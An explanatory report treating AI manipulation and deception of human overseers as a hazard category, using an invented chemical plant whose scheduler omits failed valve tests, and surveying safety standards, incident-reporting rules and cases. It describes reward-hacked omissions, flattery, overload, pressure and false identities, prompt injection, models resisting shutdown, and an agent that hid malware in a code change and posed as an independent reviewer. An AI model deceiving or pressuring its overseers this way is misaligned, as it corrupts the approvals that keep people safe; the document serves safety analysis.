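# Manipulation and Deception of Human Overseers as a Hazard Category

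## Hazard logs, barriers and the people who oversee an AI system

Safety engineers identify how a system could kill people or cause other serious losses, and put measures in place to prevent this. In the chemical, aviation, rail and defence industries, they record each danger in a hazard log and name the people who must approve, review or certify the system. AI systems have begun to advise those people. An AI system that misleads or pressures them can bring a plant into a dangerous state without operating any equipment itself, because the people will give the order.

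An *overseer* is anyone whose decisions help keep an AI system safe. *Manipulation* is any conduct by the system that changes an overseer's safety decision by corrupting or bypassing their judgement of the evidence. Whether it also requires intent is disputed. *Deception* is manipulation that works through a false belief, which can come from a false statement, an omission or a misleading selection of facts.

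### An invented chemical plant

This example and its numbers are invented. A chemical plant runs a reactor under pressure. If the pressure gets too high, a relief valve opens and vents the vessel before it bursts. The valve sits idle for nearly all of its life, so without a test, nobody can tell a valve that has rusted shut from a working one until the pressure rises.

An AI system plans the plant's maintenance each week, using sensor data, old test results and the contractors' calendars. It can recommend, but not order, that a relief-valve test be postponed. A shift supervisor approves or rejects the recommendation. A safety engineer reviews the approvals every week, and an outside assessor renews the plant's safety certificate every year.

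Postponing a test increases the chance that the valve will fail when the plant needs it. Suppose that valves of this type jam at a constant rate of λ per year and that only a test reveals the jam. At a time t after a good test, the chance that the valve has jammed is about λt, as long as λt is small, so the average over a test interval T is about λT/2. With λ = 0.02 and a test every year, the valve has on average a 1% chance of failing to open when needed. Testing every two years instead raises that to 2%, which a supervisor might sensibly accept if the contractor is unavailable. But her estimate of λ comes from test records that the AI system summarises. If the summary leaves out a run of failed tests and the true rate is 0.1, the two-year figure is nearer 10%, and she accepts five times the risk she thinks she is accepting.

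The set-up is close to real practice. In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (2026), the consultant Koelemij lists predictive maintenance, alarm analysis and operator decision support among the current uses of AI in the process industries. Regulators take the testing of relief valves seriously. The US rule on highly hazardous chemicals, reproduced in the Department of Energy's *Mechanical Integrity* (2004), covers relief devices by name. According to the summary *OSHA's RAGAGEP Explained*, test frequency under that rule follows the manufacturer's recommendations and good engineering practice, and operating experience can be a reason to test more often.

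In Britain, a "competent person" examines pressure equipment and must agree to any postponement of the examination, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000 (PSSR)*. If that person works for the plant's company, they must be independent of operations and have enough authority to stop the equipment. The law allows each examination to be postponed only once, and only if this creates no danger. The invented plant is laxer, because the supervisor who approves the delay also runs the shift.

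### Losses, hazards, causes and barriers

A *loss* is harm to anything that people value, such as a life, a vessel, a river or a company's secrets. A *hazard* is a state of the system that, together with unfavourable conditions, leads to a loss. The *STPA Handbook*, the manual for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, separates the two by what engineers can control. Engineers at a nuclear plant can control a radioactive release but not the wind that carries it towards a town, so the release is the hazard and deaths in the town are the loss. At the invented plant, the hazard is a reactor under pressure with no working way to vent it.

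A *cause* is anything that brings the hazard about, such as a rusted valve, a skipped test or a wrong number in a summary. The handbook lists confusing causes with hazards as a common mistake, and gives "brake failure" and "operator is distracted" as examples of causes mistaken for hazards. The mistake matters because analysts who record one cause as the hazard easily overlook the other causes.

Other definitions are looser. The US Department of Defense's military standard *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) defines a hazard as any real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) uses an international definition, "potential source of harm". Under that definition, an engineer could enter "the AI system" in the log, much as one might enter a tank of chlorine. The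 entry would be true, but nobody could act on it, so it is more useful to ask which state must never occur.

*Risk* combines the severity of a loss with its likelihood. A *barrier* is a measure that stops a cause from producing the hazardous event, or stops that event from producing harm. Engineers often draw barriers on a bow-tie diagram, with causes on the left, one event in the middle and consequences on the right. In *Safety barriers*, Sklet (2006) found no common definition of the term in the literature. Chemical engineers have a strict definition in AIChE's *CCPS Process Safety Glossary*, which requires a barrier to be effective, independent, auditable and able to perform its function on its own.

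*Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, by Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), three safety specialists at the energy company Equinor, divides barriers into technical elements, such as an engineered shutdown system, and operational elements, which are safety-critical tasks that people carry out. The relief valve is a technical element, and the supervisor's approval is an operational one. On the chemical engineers' test, her approval is auditable because it leaves a signature, and effective if she rejects bad recommendations. It is independent only to the extent that she learns about the valve from somewhere other than the system whose recommendation she is judging.

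### Identify, rate, reduce, accept, review

Hazard management is a cycle that begins with identifying what could go wrong. Teams use checklists, accident histories and structured exercises such as the hazard and operability study, in which they ask what happens if each function comes too early, too late or not at all. UK MOD's *SMP05. Hazard Identification and Analysis* advises combining techniques, since no single one is likely to suffice. A team that asks what happens if a relief-valve test comes too late will quickly find the physical hazard, but the question does not reveal why a competent supervisor would agree to the delay.

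The next step is to rate each hazard's severity and likelihood. The Department of Defense standard has four severity categories. The highest, Catastrophic, means the hazard could cause death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. The lowest, Negligible, means a loss of less than $100,000 and no lost working day. Likelihood runs from Frequent down to Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million, with a separate level for hazards that designers have eliminated. A matrix combines severity and likelihood into a risk level. A burst reactor is Catastrophic, so its risk is High if the likelihood is Occasional, Serious if it is Remote, and Medium if it is Improbable. A representative of the users must formally concur before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk, but the standard does not require this for a Medium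 risk. Rating the burst reactor "Improbable" when the evidence supports "Remote" therefore removes the need for that representative's consent.

The team then chooses measures in a fixed order of preference. The best option is a design without the hazard, followed by design changes that reduce the risk, engineered safety devices, warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. The department advises against relying on the last group alone when the result could be Catastrophic or Critical, and training and warnings are never enough to label a hazard Eliminated. A supervisor's approval, like any other human sign-off on an AI system's recommendation, is a procedure, so it belongs in the last group.

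Some risk usually remains, and someone with the proper authority must accept it before people are exposed to it. British defence projects must show that the remaining risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", and the UK MOD requires them to reduce an intolerable risk whatever the cost. Review never stops, because accident reports and user feedback can show that a risk is larger than the team believed. The authority must then decide again whether to accept it.

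The *hazard log* is a maintained record of each hazard, its causes, its rating, its barriers, their owners and the evidence that the barriers work. UK MOD's *Hazard Log* (2022) sets several rules that matter for an AI adviser. Every control measure has an owner. One administrator edits the log and everyone else has read-only access, although an AI system that drafts the administrator's entries could shape the log without editing rights. Nobody deletes an entry, and a hazard that no longer applies stays on file with a justification. The log covers conceivable accidents as well as past ones, so a plant need not wait for a proven case of manipulation before it opens an entry.

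Engineers use the hazard log to build a *safety case*, which UK MOD's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) defines as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. *Certification* is a formal statement that the system meets its requirements, made by someone with recognised standing, usually from outside the operating team. That person seldom begins by examining the system itself. *Safety Management*, an older article on defence engineering, describes the evidence in the hazard log as central to the documents that a safety assessor would require. An error in the log can therefore end up in the certificate.

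### Five kinds of overseer

Overseers differ in what they decide and how long after the event they decide it. The table lists the usual roles and who fills them at the invented plant.

| Role | Decision | At the plant | What the AI system supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Runs, adjusts or stops the equipment | Control-room operator | The list of equipment due or overdue for maintenance |
| Approver | Permits or refuses a particular action | Shift supervisor | The recommendation and the reasons for it |
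| Reviewer | Looks over past decisions and reopens doubtful ones | Safety engineer, weekly | The summary of the week's postponements |
| Auditor | Checks whether people followed the procedure | Company auditor | The reasons on file for each approval |
| Certifier | States formally that the system meets its requirements | Outside assessor, yearly | Reliability figures in the evidence file |

Each of these people acts on what they believe about the plant. The *STPA Handbook* uses the term *process model* for a controller's beliefs about the thing it controls; in a human, this is usually called a mental model. A skilled driver who believes the car is in Park when it is in Reverse will still do something dangerous. Feedback keeps the model accurate, and at the plant much of that feedback passes through the scheduling system, but the operator can walk over to the vessel and the assessor can ask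 for the original test sheets. How the plant arranges their work determines how much the overseers rely on the system. Under the arrangement in the table, one slanted summary could reach all five.

Ringstad and colleagues judge that current proposals for managing AI risk rely too heavily on humans as the ultimate barrier and assume that human oversight is possible and feasible. They are assessing the literature rather than measuring how overseers perform, but most approval steps do rest on the assumption they identify.

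### When overseers cannot redo the work

Redoing a calculation is one of the strongest ways to check it, because the new answer does not depend on the honesty or skill of whoever did it first. The supervisor at the hypothetical plant cannot do this for most of what the scheduler produces, since the system draws on ten years of readings from 400 valves and the supervisor has perhaps ten minutes. Requiring staff to redo everything by hand would defeat the purpose of the system, which the plant bought because it can weigh more data than they can.

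Her remaining checks are weaker. She can ask whether the reasons are consistent, but a coherent account may still leave out the failed tests. Looking up one or two of the facts helps only if she happens to pick the false ones. She can also rely on the system's record, but for relief valves that record is very little evidence, because a bad postponement does no visible harm until the pressure rises.

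The gap also widens when an AI system's decisions are hard to explain. The IET notes that deep learning, currently the dominant technique, makes it particularly difficult to see into a model and validate it. The gap widens further when staff lose skills in the tasks that a system takes over, which Ringstad and colleagues list as an organisational risk. A safety engineer who could once have rebuilt the schedule from the raw records may not be able to after five years without practice.

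A human who reviews an AI system's recommendations is a barrier only if she can tell bad ones from good ones. Koelemij argues that risk comes more from a system's authority, meaning what it may change in the world, than from its capability. He says that while a system only advises, a human stands between the recommendation and the consequence, and the safety discussion "remains relatively familiar". He grants that advice can influence action and that an adviser may mislead. But a reviewer who cannot judge the recommendations will tend either to approve nearly everything or to ignore the system. If she approves nearly everything, the system has authority it was never formally given.

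His remedy is to keep independent protection layers out of the AI system's reach, so that it can never alter shutdown logic or trip settings. This is sound advice, and it prevents direct interference. But the scheduler in the example never touches the relief valve, which is one of these layers. It only influences when somebody finds out whether the valve works. The plant also already complies with the IET's suggested rule that an AI assistant may not approve safety-related activities without human oversight.

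### The hazard in one sentence

The hazard is that *an overseer authorises an unsafe state because the system has corrupted the judgement behind the authorisation*. The overseer has real authority and uses it properly, no component has failed, and no intruder has got in. The word "corrupted" excludes cases where a supervisor sees the full evidence and chooses badly, or where a valve jams despite a fair and complete report.

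This sentence breaks two of the *STPA Handbook*'s rules for writing hazards. It contains the word "unsafe", which the handbook excludes as circular, and everything after "because" is a cause rather than part of the hazard. Both rules are reasonable, and a working log needs something more concrete. The handbook's format joins a system, a condition and the losses it can lead to, so the plant's entry might read: "Plant runs its reactor under pressure with no working way to vent it [loss of life; loss of the vessel]." The postponed test would be listed beneath it as one of the causes.

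Listing manipulation only as a cause of one physical hazard, as the log might list rust, would understate its reach. Rust affects one valve, but a supervisor who has been misled about the plant may also approve a disabled alarm or a late inspection on another unit. The log would record each of those under a different physical hazard, with a different owner. The broader failure of oversight, in which approvals no longer track the evidence, deserves its own entry and an owner responsible for the quality of the information that reaches the supervisor, the engineer and the assessor.

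## What existing hazard and incident categories cover

The older safety standards have no category called corrupted oversight. Some of their categories are broad enough to include it, but each would lead an investigator towards the wrong cause. The documents that name deception come from robot ethics, aviation guidance and, since 2025, rules for AI developers.

### Standards for machinery, weapons and safety systems

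The machinery standard ISO 12100 (2010) has an annex of example hazards, sorted mostly by physical origin: mechanical, electrical, thermal, noise, vibration, radiation, substances, ergonomics and the machine's surroundings. Ergonomics is the closest category to deception of overseers. It covers the design and position of displays as well as mental overload and underload, which, according to the annex, can lead to injury through human error. An engineer could classify a misleading summary as an ergonomic hazard, but the usual remedies are for displays that are hard to read. The summary at the invented chemical plant is easy to read but omits the failed tests.

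The US defence standard MIL-STD-882E has no fixed list of hazards, so analysts draw up their own for each system. It does rank software by degree of control, in five categories with Autonomous at the top. The fourth, Influential, covers software that generates safety-related information for an operator's decisions, where avoiding a mishap does not depend on the operator acting. The plant's scheduler probably belongs there, or one category higher if the team judges its information to be safety-critical. Even when the outcome could be Catastrophic, Influential software gets only the third of five levels of scrutiny: the team analyses its requirements and architecture and runs safety tests, but need not examine the detailed design or the code. This lighter scrutiny is reasonable for a pressure gauge, but much less so for software that can shape what the operator believes.

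IEC 61508, the basic standard for electronic safety systems, divides failures into random and systematic. A random hardware failure comes from degradation and happens at an unpredictable time, so engineers can assign it a failure rate. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a wrong specification or a software bug, and only a change to the design, manufacture, procedures or documents will remove it. When an AI system slants a summary, no hardware has degraded, so the failure has to be systematic. The standard addresses systematic failures through disciplined development and testing, which works as long as a fault appears in testing as it would in service. If a system summarises honestly whenever a request looks like a test and slants its summaries otherwise, the fault is still systematic, but a clean test result is little evidence that the fault is absent. The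 2010 edition also requires analysts to consider malevolent or unauthorised action, which is most naturally read as action by a human attacker.

Computer scientists Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and colleagues (2004) presented a finer scheme in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They classified faults by eight either-or distinctions, such as hardware or software, development or operation, natural or human-made, and malicious or non-malicious, and judged 31 of the 256 possible combinations likely. They counted a fault as malicious only if a human introduced it with the aim of harming the system.

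Suppose the scheduler learned in training that supervisors reject fewer recommendations when the summary leaves out failed tests. Under this scheme, its developers introduced a non-malicious software fault during development. That is a reasonable account of who is responsible, but it suggests that the omissions will be scattered like the effects of any other bug, when they would cluster wherever they win an approval. The same paper's classification of *failures* fits better. The summary is a content failure, because the information is wrong, and an unsignalled one, because no warning comes with it.

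### Misleading data, conflicting messages and operator error

Aviation has a term for wrong information that comes without a warning, and it limits the probability of this happening. On a satellite-guided approach, the aircraft's receiver calculates its position and a *protection level*, a bound that the true position error should almost never exceed. If the protection level exceeds a fixed *alert limit*, the equipment alerts the pilot, who can no longer rely on the guidance. *Hazardously misleading information* occurs when the true error exceeds the alert limit and the pilot does not receive an alert in time. For one class of approach with vertical guidance, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets a vertical alert limit of 50 metres and allows ten seconds for the alert. The probability of a missed alert must be no more than two in ten million per approach.

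Much of this applies to the plant. Suppose the supervisor would refuse any postponement that raised the valve's average chance of failure above 5%. With a two-year interval, that chance is about λ, so her alert limit is λ = 0.05. The summary implies that λ is 0.02 when it is actually 0.1, and nothing warns her. Requiring an error bound on every summary, and an alarm when the bound is too wide, would be a real improvement.

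Aviation can assume that satellite navigation errors don't depend on the pilot's decisions. Satellite clocks drift and the atmosphere delays signals whether or not a pilot is about to descend through cloud, so engineers can measure the errors and bound their distribution. The plant can't make the same assumption about its adviser, whose omissions may depend on what the overseer is about to decide. A summary that is accurate for 399 of the plant's 400 valves has an error rate of 0.25%, but that low rate doesn't make it safe to rely on if the remaining valve is the one whose test she is being asked to postpone.

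A *Byzantine fault* occurs when one component sends conflicting messages to different receivers. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. With unsigned messages, agreement despite *m* traitors requires at least 3*m* + 1 generals. Three generals are too few for even one traitor, because a lieutenant who hears "attack" from the commander, and hears from the other lieutenant that the commander said "retreat", cannot tell which of them is lying. If the generals can sign their messages so that nobody can forge or alter them, this minimum no longer applies.

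At the plant, the scheduler might tell the supervisor that the contractor is unavailable and tell the safety engineer that the test is not yet due. They could catch this by comparing what they were told, which is the simplest form of the Byzantine remedy, but comparison does not expose a falsehood told consistently to everyone. The algorithms guarantee that loyal lieutenants reach the same decision, and that they follow the commander's order if the commander is loyal. If the commander is a traitor, the lieutenants only have to agree on a plan, so sending the same slanted summary to all five overseers would meet the conditions. The receivers in the theory are also processors running a fixed procedure, so it does not cover messages that hurry, flatter or tire a human overseer.

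The remaining category is *operator error*, where most investigators would probably file the supervisor's approval. *Human Error* (1990), by the psychologist James Reason, distinguishes slips and lapses, in which people fail to do what they intended, from mistakes, in which they carry out a plan that was wrong. Her approval is a mistake in this sense, so the label is accurate but incomplete. If the investigation stops there, the company retrains or replaces her, and the next supervisor receives the same summary. An investigator who goes on to ask what information she had when she signed might find the missing tests.

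### Two engineering documents that name the hazard

BS 8611, the British guide to the ethical design of robots, is an exception because its 2016 edition lists deception among its "ethical hazards", alongside loss of trust, invasion of privacy and addiction to robots. The British Standards Institution replaced that edition in 2023 but kept the approach, in which designers assess ethical harms much as they assess physical ones. The entry includes unintentional deception, so an engineer can log a case without proving intent.

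Its advice, though, is to avoid deception through a robot's behaviour or appearance and to make clear that the robot is a machine. This is meant to protect people who might mistake a machine for a companion. The supervisor already knows that the scheduler is software, so a label saying so would not help her.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper on machine learning comes closer. Issue 2 (2024) covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. One objective requires an applicant to ensure that the system carries no risk of creating over-reliance or attachment, encouraging addictive behaviour, or manipulating the end user. In aviation the end user is typically a pilot or an air traffic controller, so the paper treats the manipulation of an operator as a risk to design against.

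The objective sets a standard of "no risk", which nobody can demonstrate for any hazard, and provides no scale of severity or likelihood to use instead. It also protects only the end user, although the agency's certification staff are overseers too. They judge the applicant's evidence, which an AI system may have helped to write.

### California's SB 53

Unlike hazard lists, official incident categories can oblige someone to tell the authorities. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was enacted in September 2025 and defines four "critical safety incidents" (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Two of them, theft of or tampering with a model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model's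 use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Only the fourth requires no injury or damage, so a developer may have to report a deception that its staff caught before it caused harm.

The deception counts only if it happens outside any evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Training the model must also have taken more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if it involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The plant case meets almost none of these conditions. Its supervisor works for a customer, not for the developer, and a burst reactor that killed a dozen people would be below the threshold.

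Developers of such models must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public may also report incidents, through a confidential portal linked from the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The safety frameworks they publish must address models that circumvent oversight. The public will see only anonymised totals, in a yearly report starting in 2027.

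In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the software platform Hugging Face. California said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI then asked for a stricter law. It wanted developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

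In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging a public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher figure than it had made public, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The number of these episodes that involved deceiving staff is not public. If the allegation is right, the state can remain unaware of many control failures until it investigates. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, concludes that California still has to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. New York and Illinois have adopted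 similar frameworks, so the choice of threshold matters beyond California.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but companies sign it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires every signatory to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. A certifier could well count as a high-stakes decision-maker, but it is less clear whether a shift supervisor would, even though her decisions can kill people. Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the Code lists deception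 among its possible sources.

Together, these two entries describe the hazard better than anything in the older standards. But they list risks to assess, while the duty to report applies to "serious incidents", which are defined by their actual consequences. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. If a model misleads an assessor and a colleague notices before any harm results, the episode belongs in the developer's risk assessment but would not normally trigger a report.

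### The "SI control incident"

On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) jointly published ten practices for handling incidents in the training and evaluation of AI agents. The three US agencies use "super intelligence" (SI) where others write AI because of an executive order, which ExecutiveGov describes in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. According to the National Law Review, an *SI control incident* occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator uses to limit the task or ensure human oversight. A *near-miss* is an event that fell short of this but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

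The October definition differs from earlier practice by treating the agent itself as the source of the problem, with no attacker needed behind it. NIST's glossary entry for *security incident* mainly covers events that jeopardise an information system or its data, although it also includes violations of security policy, which an agent could commit. An earlier CISA exercise on AI incidents, reported by SecurityWeek, also focused on harm to the AI system and connected systems. In May 2026, the NIST computer scientist Nelson (2026) still described AI as a possible "deceiver" in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, but one serving a human attacker or defender.

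A slanted maintenance summary would probably qualify if the omission was significant and nobody had asked for it, because the supervisor's approval is a control that ensures human oversight. The agencies' examples cover unauthorised control of physical equipment, messages to outsiders, financial transactions and the exploitation of weaknesses left by human error. None involves an agent misinforming the person it reports to, so a company that worked from the examples could easily miss a slanted summary.

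An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. In a *prompt injection*, someone plants text in material that an AI system will read, and the system follows it as a command. The agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, along with those of a model that someone has given a hidden backdoor. Suppose a contractor who wants to hide poor workmanship plants a line in the test records telling the scheduler to leave out failures. The supervisor sees the same incomplete summary and the valve is just as likely to be jammed, but this no longer counts as a control incident.

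In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company argues that the exclusion creates a blind spot for affected organisations. He sells products to such organisations, but his point is valid. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that different causes may need different investigations even where the result looks the same, which is a reason to keep the distinction. A developer who finds an injection will look for the intruder rather than examine the training. A hazard log can address both concerns by listing injection and training as separate causes of one hazard.

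Reporting these incidents is voluntary. The agencies invite organisations to share control incidents and near-misses with a centre at NIST and another at the NSA, after meeting any existing legal duties, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA. The Vanguard USA notes that the guidance is mainly for those who train or evaluate highly capable agents. A chemical plant that only uses such an agent is therefore a marginal part of its audience.

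| Category | Does a deception caught in time count? | Who reports | To whom, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident (SB 53) | Yes, if it is aimed at the developer and shows increased catastrophic risk | Frontier developers must; the public may | California's Office of Emergency Services, 15 days after discovery; a suitable authority within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
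| Serious incident (EU Code) | Not normally | Signatories, under the Code | AI Office and national authorities, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| SI control incident or near-miss | Yes, if uninstructed and significant | Organisations that train or evaluate agents may | Centres at NIST and the NSA, no fixed deadline |

One case shows how differently the same event is classified under existing categories. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents a cybersecurity exercise with open internet access and some safeguards switched off. Eurasia Review reports that the institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm.

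The maintainer was an approver in the full sense, and the agent tried to corrupt the approval. SB 53's deception clause would not cover this because the target was an outsider, not the developer. The EU deadlines would not apply either, because no serious harm followed. The October definition fits well, since nobody instructed the agent to contact the maintainer, but it does not require anyone to report.

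Comparing records is also difficult because the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to harm. In the entry *AI Models Defy Shutdown*, its news monitor applies the word to tests in which models resisted shutdown and threatened engineers with blackmail, though this label is machine-generated and not an official OECD view. A safety engineer would call those events near misses, if anything, and use "hazard" for the state that makes them dangerous. A search for "hazards" will therefore return events in the OECD's records and dangerous states in safety engineering records.

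NIST may eventually cover these cases in its main incident-response guide. According to MeriTalk, the agency is considering adding a second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm, but it has set no deadline.

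## How an AI system comes to mislead its overseers

An AI system can lead an overseer to an unsafe approval in four steps. First, something about the system, such as a goal, a habit learned in training or a fault, makes misleading output likely. Second, the output changes what the overseer sees. Third, this changes what she believes or how willing she is to say no. Fourth, she makes a decision she would not have made with the full evidence.

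At the hypothetical chemical plant, the scheduler leaves the failed tests out of its summary, the supervisor concludes that the relief valve is reliable, and she signs the postponement. This sequence can stop at any step. If someone has posted the failed test results on the control-room noticeboard, she may see them even though the summary omits them. If she never postpones a test twice, a false belief about the valve may do no harm. She may also make the wrong decision without being misled about the valve. She can suspect that it is unreliable and still sign because the system has reminded her three times that she is holding up production.

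### Where the misleading output comes from

Misleading output has three main causes: training that rewards human approval, tasks that an overseer obstructs, and faults that serve no goal.

Developers often train a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to make high-scoring outputs more likely. OpenAI uses the common term *reward hacking* for when an agent earns high scores through behaviour its designers did not intend. If the score depends on human approval, training rewards any output that wins approval, whether or not it is honest. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering.

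Suppose the developers of the plant's scheduler give it one point for each approval and none for a refusal. Suppose also that supervisors approve 60% of postponements when the summary mentions failed tests and 90% when it leaves them out. Training will then make the omission more common, even though nobody asked for it and the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

Checking reduces the reward for omissions, but reviewers must catch enough of them for a full summary to score higher. If reviewers catch a share *c* of the omissions and award no points for those, an omission earns 0.9(1 − *c*) on average, against 0.6 for a full summary, so omitting scores higher until reviewers catch a third of the omissions. If they also deduct a point for each omission they catch, that threshold falls to about 16%. Either way, training still rewards the omissions that reviewers miss, so it can favour ones that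 are harder to find.

A system can also mislead people even if its training never rewarded it for their approval. Suppose the plant tells the scheduler to keep downtime below 40 hours a month, and the valve test would push the total over that limit. The supervisor's refusal is then an obstacle to the task, and the scheduler could get around it by writing a slanted summary. Longer tasks make this more likely. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company paused internal access to one such model after seeing failures that its existing tests had not captured.

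The remaining cause is an ordinary fault. For example, technicians may record failures in a notes field that the scheduler does not read. The supervisor sees the same summary whatever the cause.

An engineer can check whether a system drops records selectively by comparing what it leaves out. A scheduler that drops records blindly should lose passed tests about as often as failed ones. If it drops 5% of the passes and 40% of the failures, something is making it drop failures more often. The cause could still be the notes field, so the engineer has to compare records in the same format. Staff can also create a slant by accident. They complain about errors that delay their work, so developers fix those and the convenient errors remain.

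The cause of a misleading report matters because different causes need different fixes. If a system omits information because it doesn't read the notes field, making it read the field fixes the problem, but that won't help if its scoring rule rewards omissions.

### The forms it takes

The table gives the main forms of misleading or manipulative output, with an example of each from the plant.

| Form | What the supervisor might receive | What it acts on |
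|---|---|---|
| False statement | A claim that the contractor is unavailable, when he is free | Her beliefs |
| Omission | A test history without the failures | Her beliefs |
| Selective evidence | Figures from the three best years out of ten | Her beliefs |
| Persuasive rationale | A polished argument for delay, attached to the schedule | Her beliefs, because she judges the argument instead of the data |
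| Flattery | Praise for the good sense of her earlier approvals | Her willingness to refuse |
| Overload | All 400 valve histories, ten minutes before the deadline | Her attention |
| Pressure | Repeated reminders of what a refusal will cost | Her willingness to refuse |
| False identity | A supporting comment that seems to come from another engineer | Her beliefs about who agrees |

A system can flatter, overload or pressure its overseers without saying anything false. In the overload case, the failed tests may well be somewhere in those 400 histories, and an auditor who later checks the file will find that the system disclosed everything.

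A false identity is a kind of false statement, but the supervisor needs a different check to expose it. She can check a claim about the valve against the original record, but to check a claim about a colleague's opinion she has to call the colleague. A persuasive rationale is harder to classify, because good engineers also give reasons for their recommendations. It becomes a problem when the argument would have been just as convincing whatever the records contained.

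Research on deceptive models covers some of these forms better than others. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), which describes work with the research group Apollo, measured "covert actions", defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. This definition covers lies and omissions but could miss flattery and pressure.

The two groups trained models to read and reason about a written rule against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, but rare, serious failures remained. Some of the improvement may have come from models recognising that they were in a test. According to OpenAI, the most common failures in actual use at the time were simpler, such as pretending to have completed a task.

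### The invented reviewer

The best-documented attempt to deceive an approver occurred in the July 2026 exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of seven models on two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an agent must, for example, find a protected piece of data. Of the 122 runs, 43 used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and Sol took the other two in a single run.

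By subtraction, nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (about one in five) included unsanctioned actions. That rate is a poor guide to how often the model would take such actions elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the nine runs were not independent. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 combined runs.

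In the most serious case, the agent attacked the wrong target, an open-source project called myNetwork. It had concluded that infecting the project would give it control of a system in the exercise, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). It proposed a change to the project's code that contained malware. The change was meant to look like a harmless repair to the maintainer, who decides what goes into the project.

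Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned him publicly that it was not. The agent altered the code to hide the evidence and argued with Demir, at one point claiming that the malicious part was left over from private testing. It then used a second account, which it had also created, to pose as a user who had reviewed the change and found nothing wrong. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a summary of the model's reasoning, in which it planned to time the second account's comment to look like independent feedback.

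Demir later told Reuters that he had not realised he was arguing with AI agents and had begun to doubt his own conclusion. He resolved his doubt by running the code in an isolated environment and using Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate it. This carried some risk because the agent briefly had access to that environment. The maintainer confirmed that the code was malicious and closed the request. The agent had also sent deceptive emails to him and another developer, some with malicious downloads, but AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

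AISI's public summary credits a human maintainer with catching the code, but SC Media's fuller account gives Demir an essential part. The difference matters when deciding what counts as a safeguard, because the maintainer's approval was a planned check, while Demir was a member of the public who happened to look. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Its staff learned of the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when security monitoring flagged data leaving through the anonymity network Tor. They ended all the runs within an hour.

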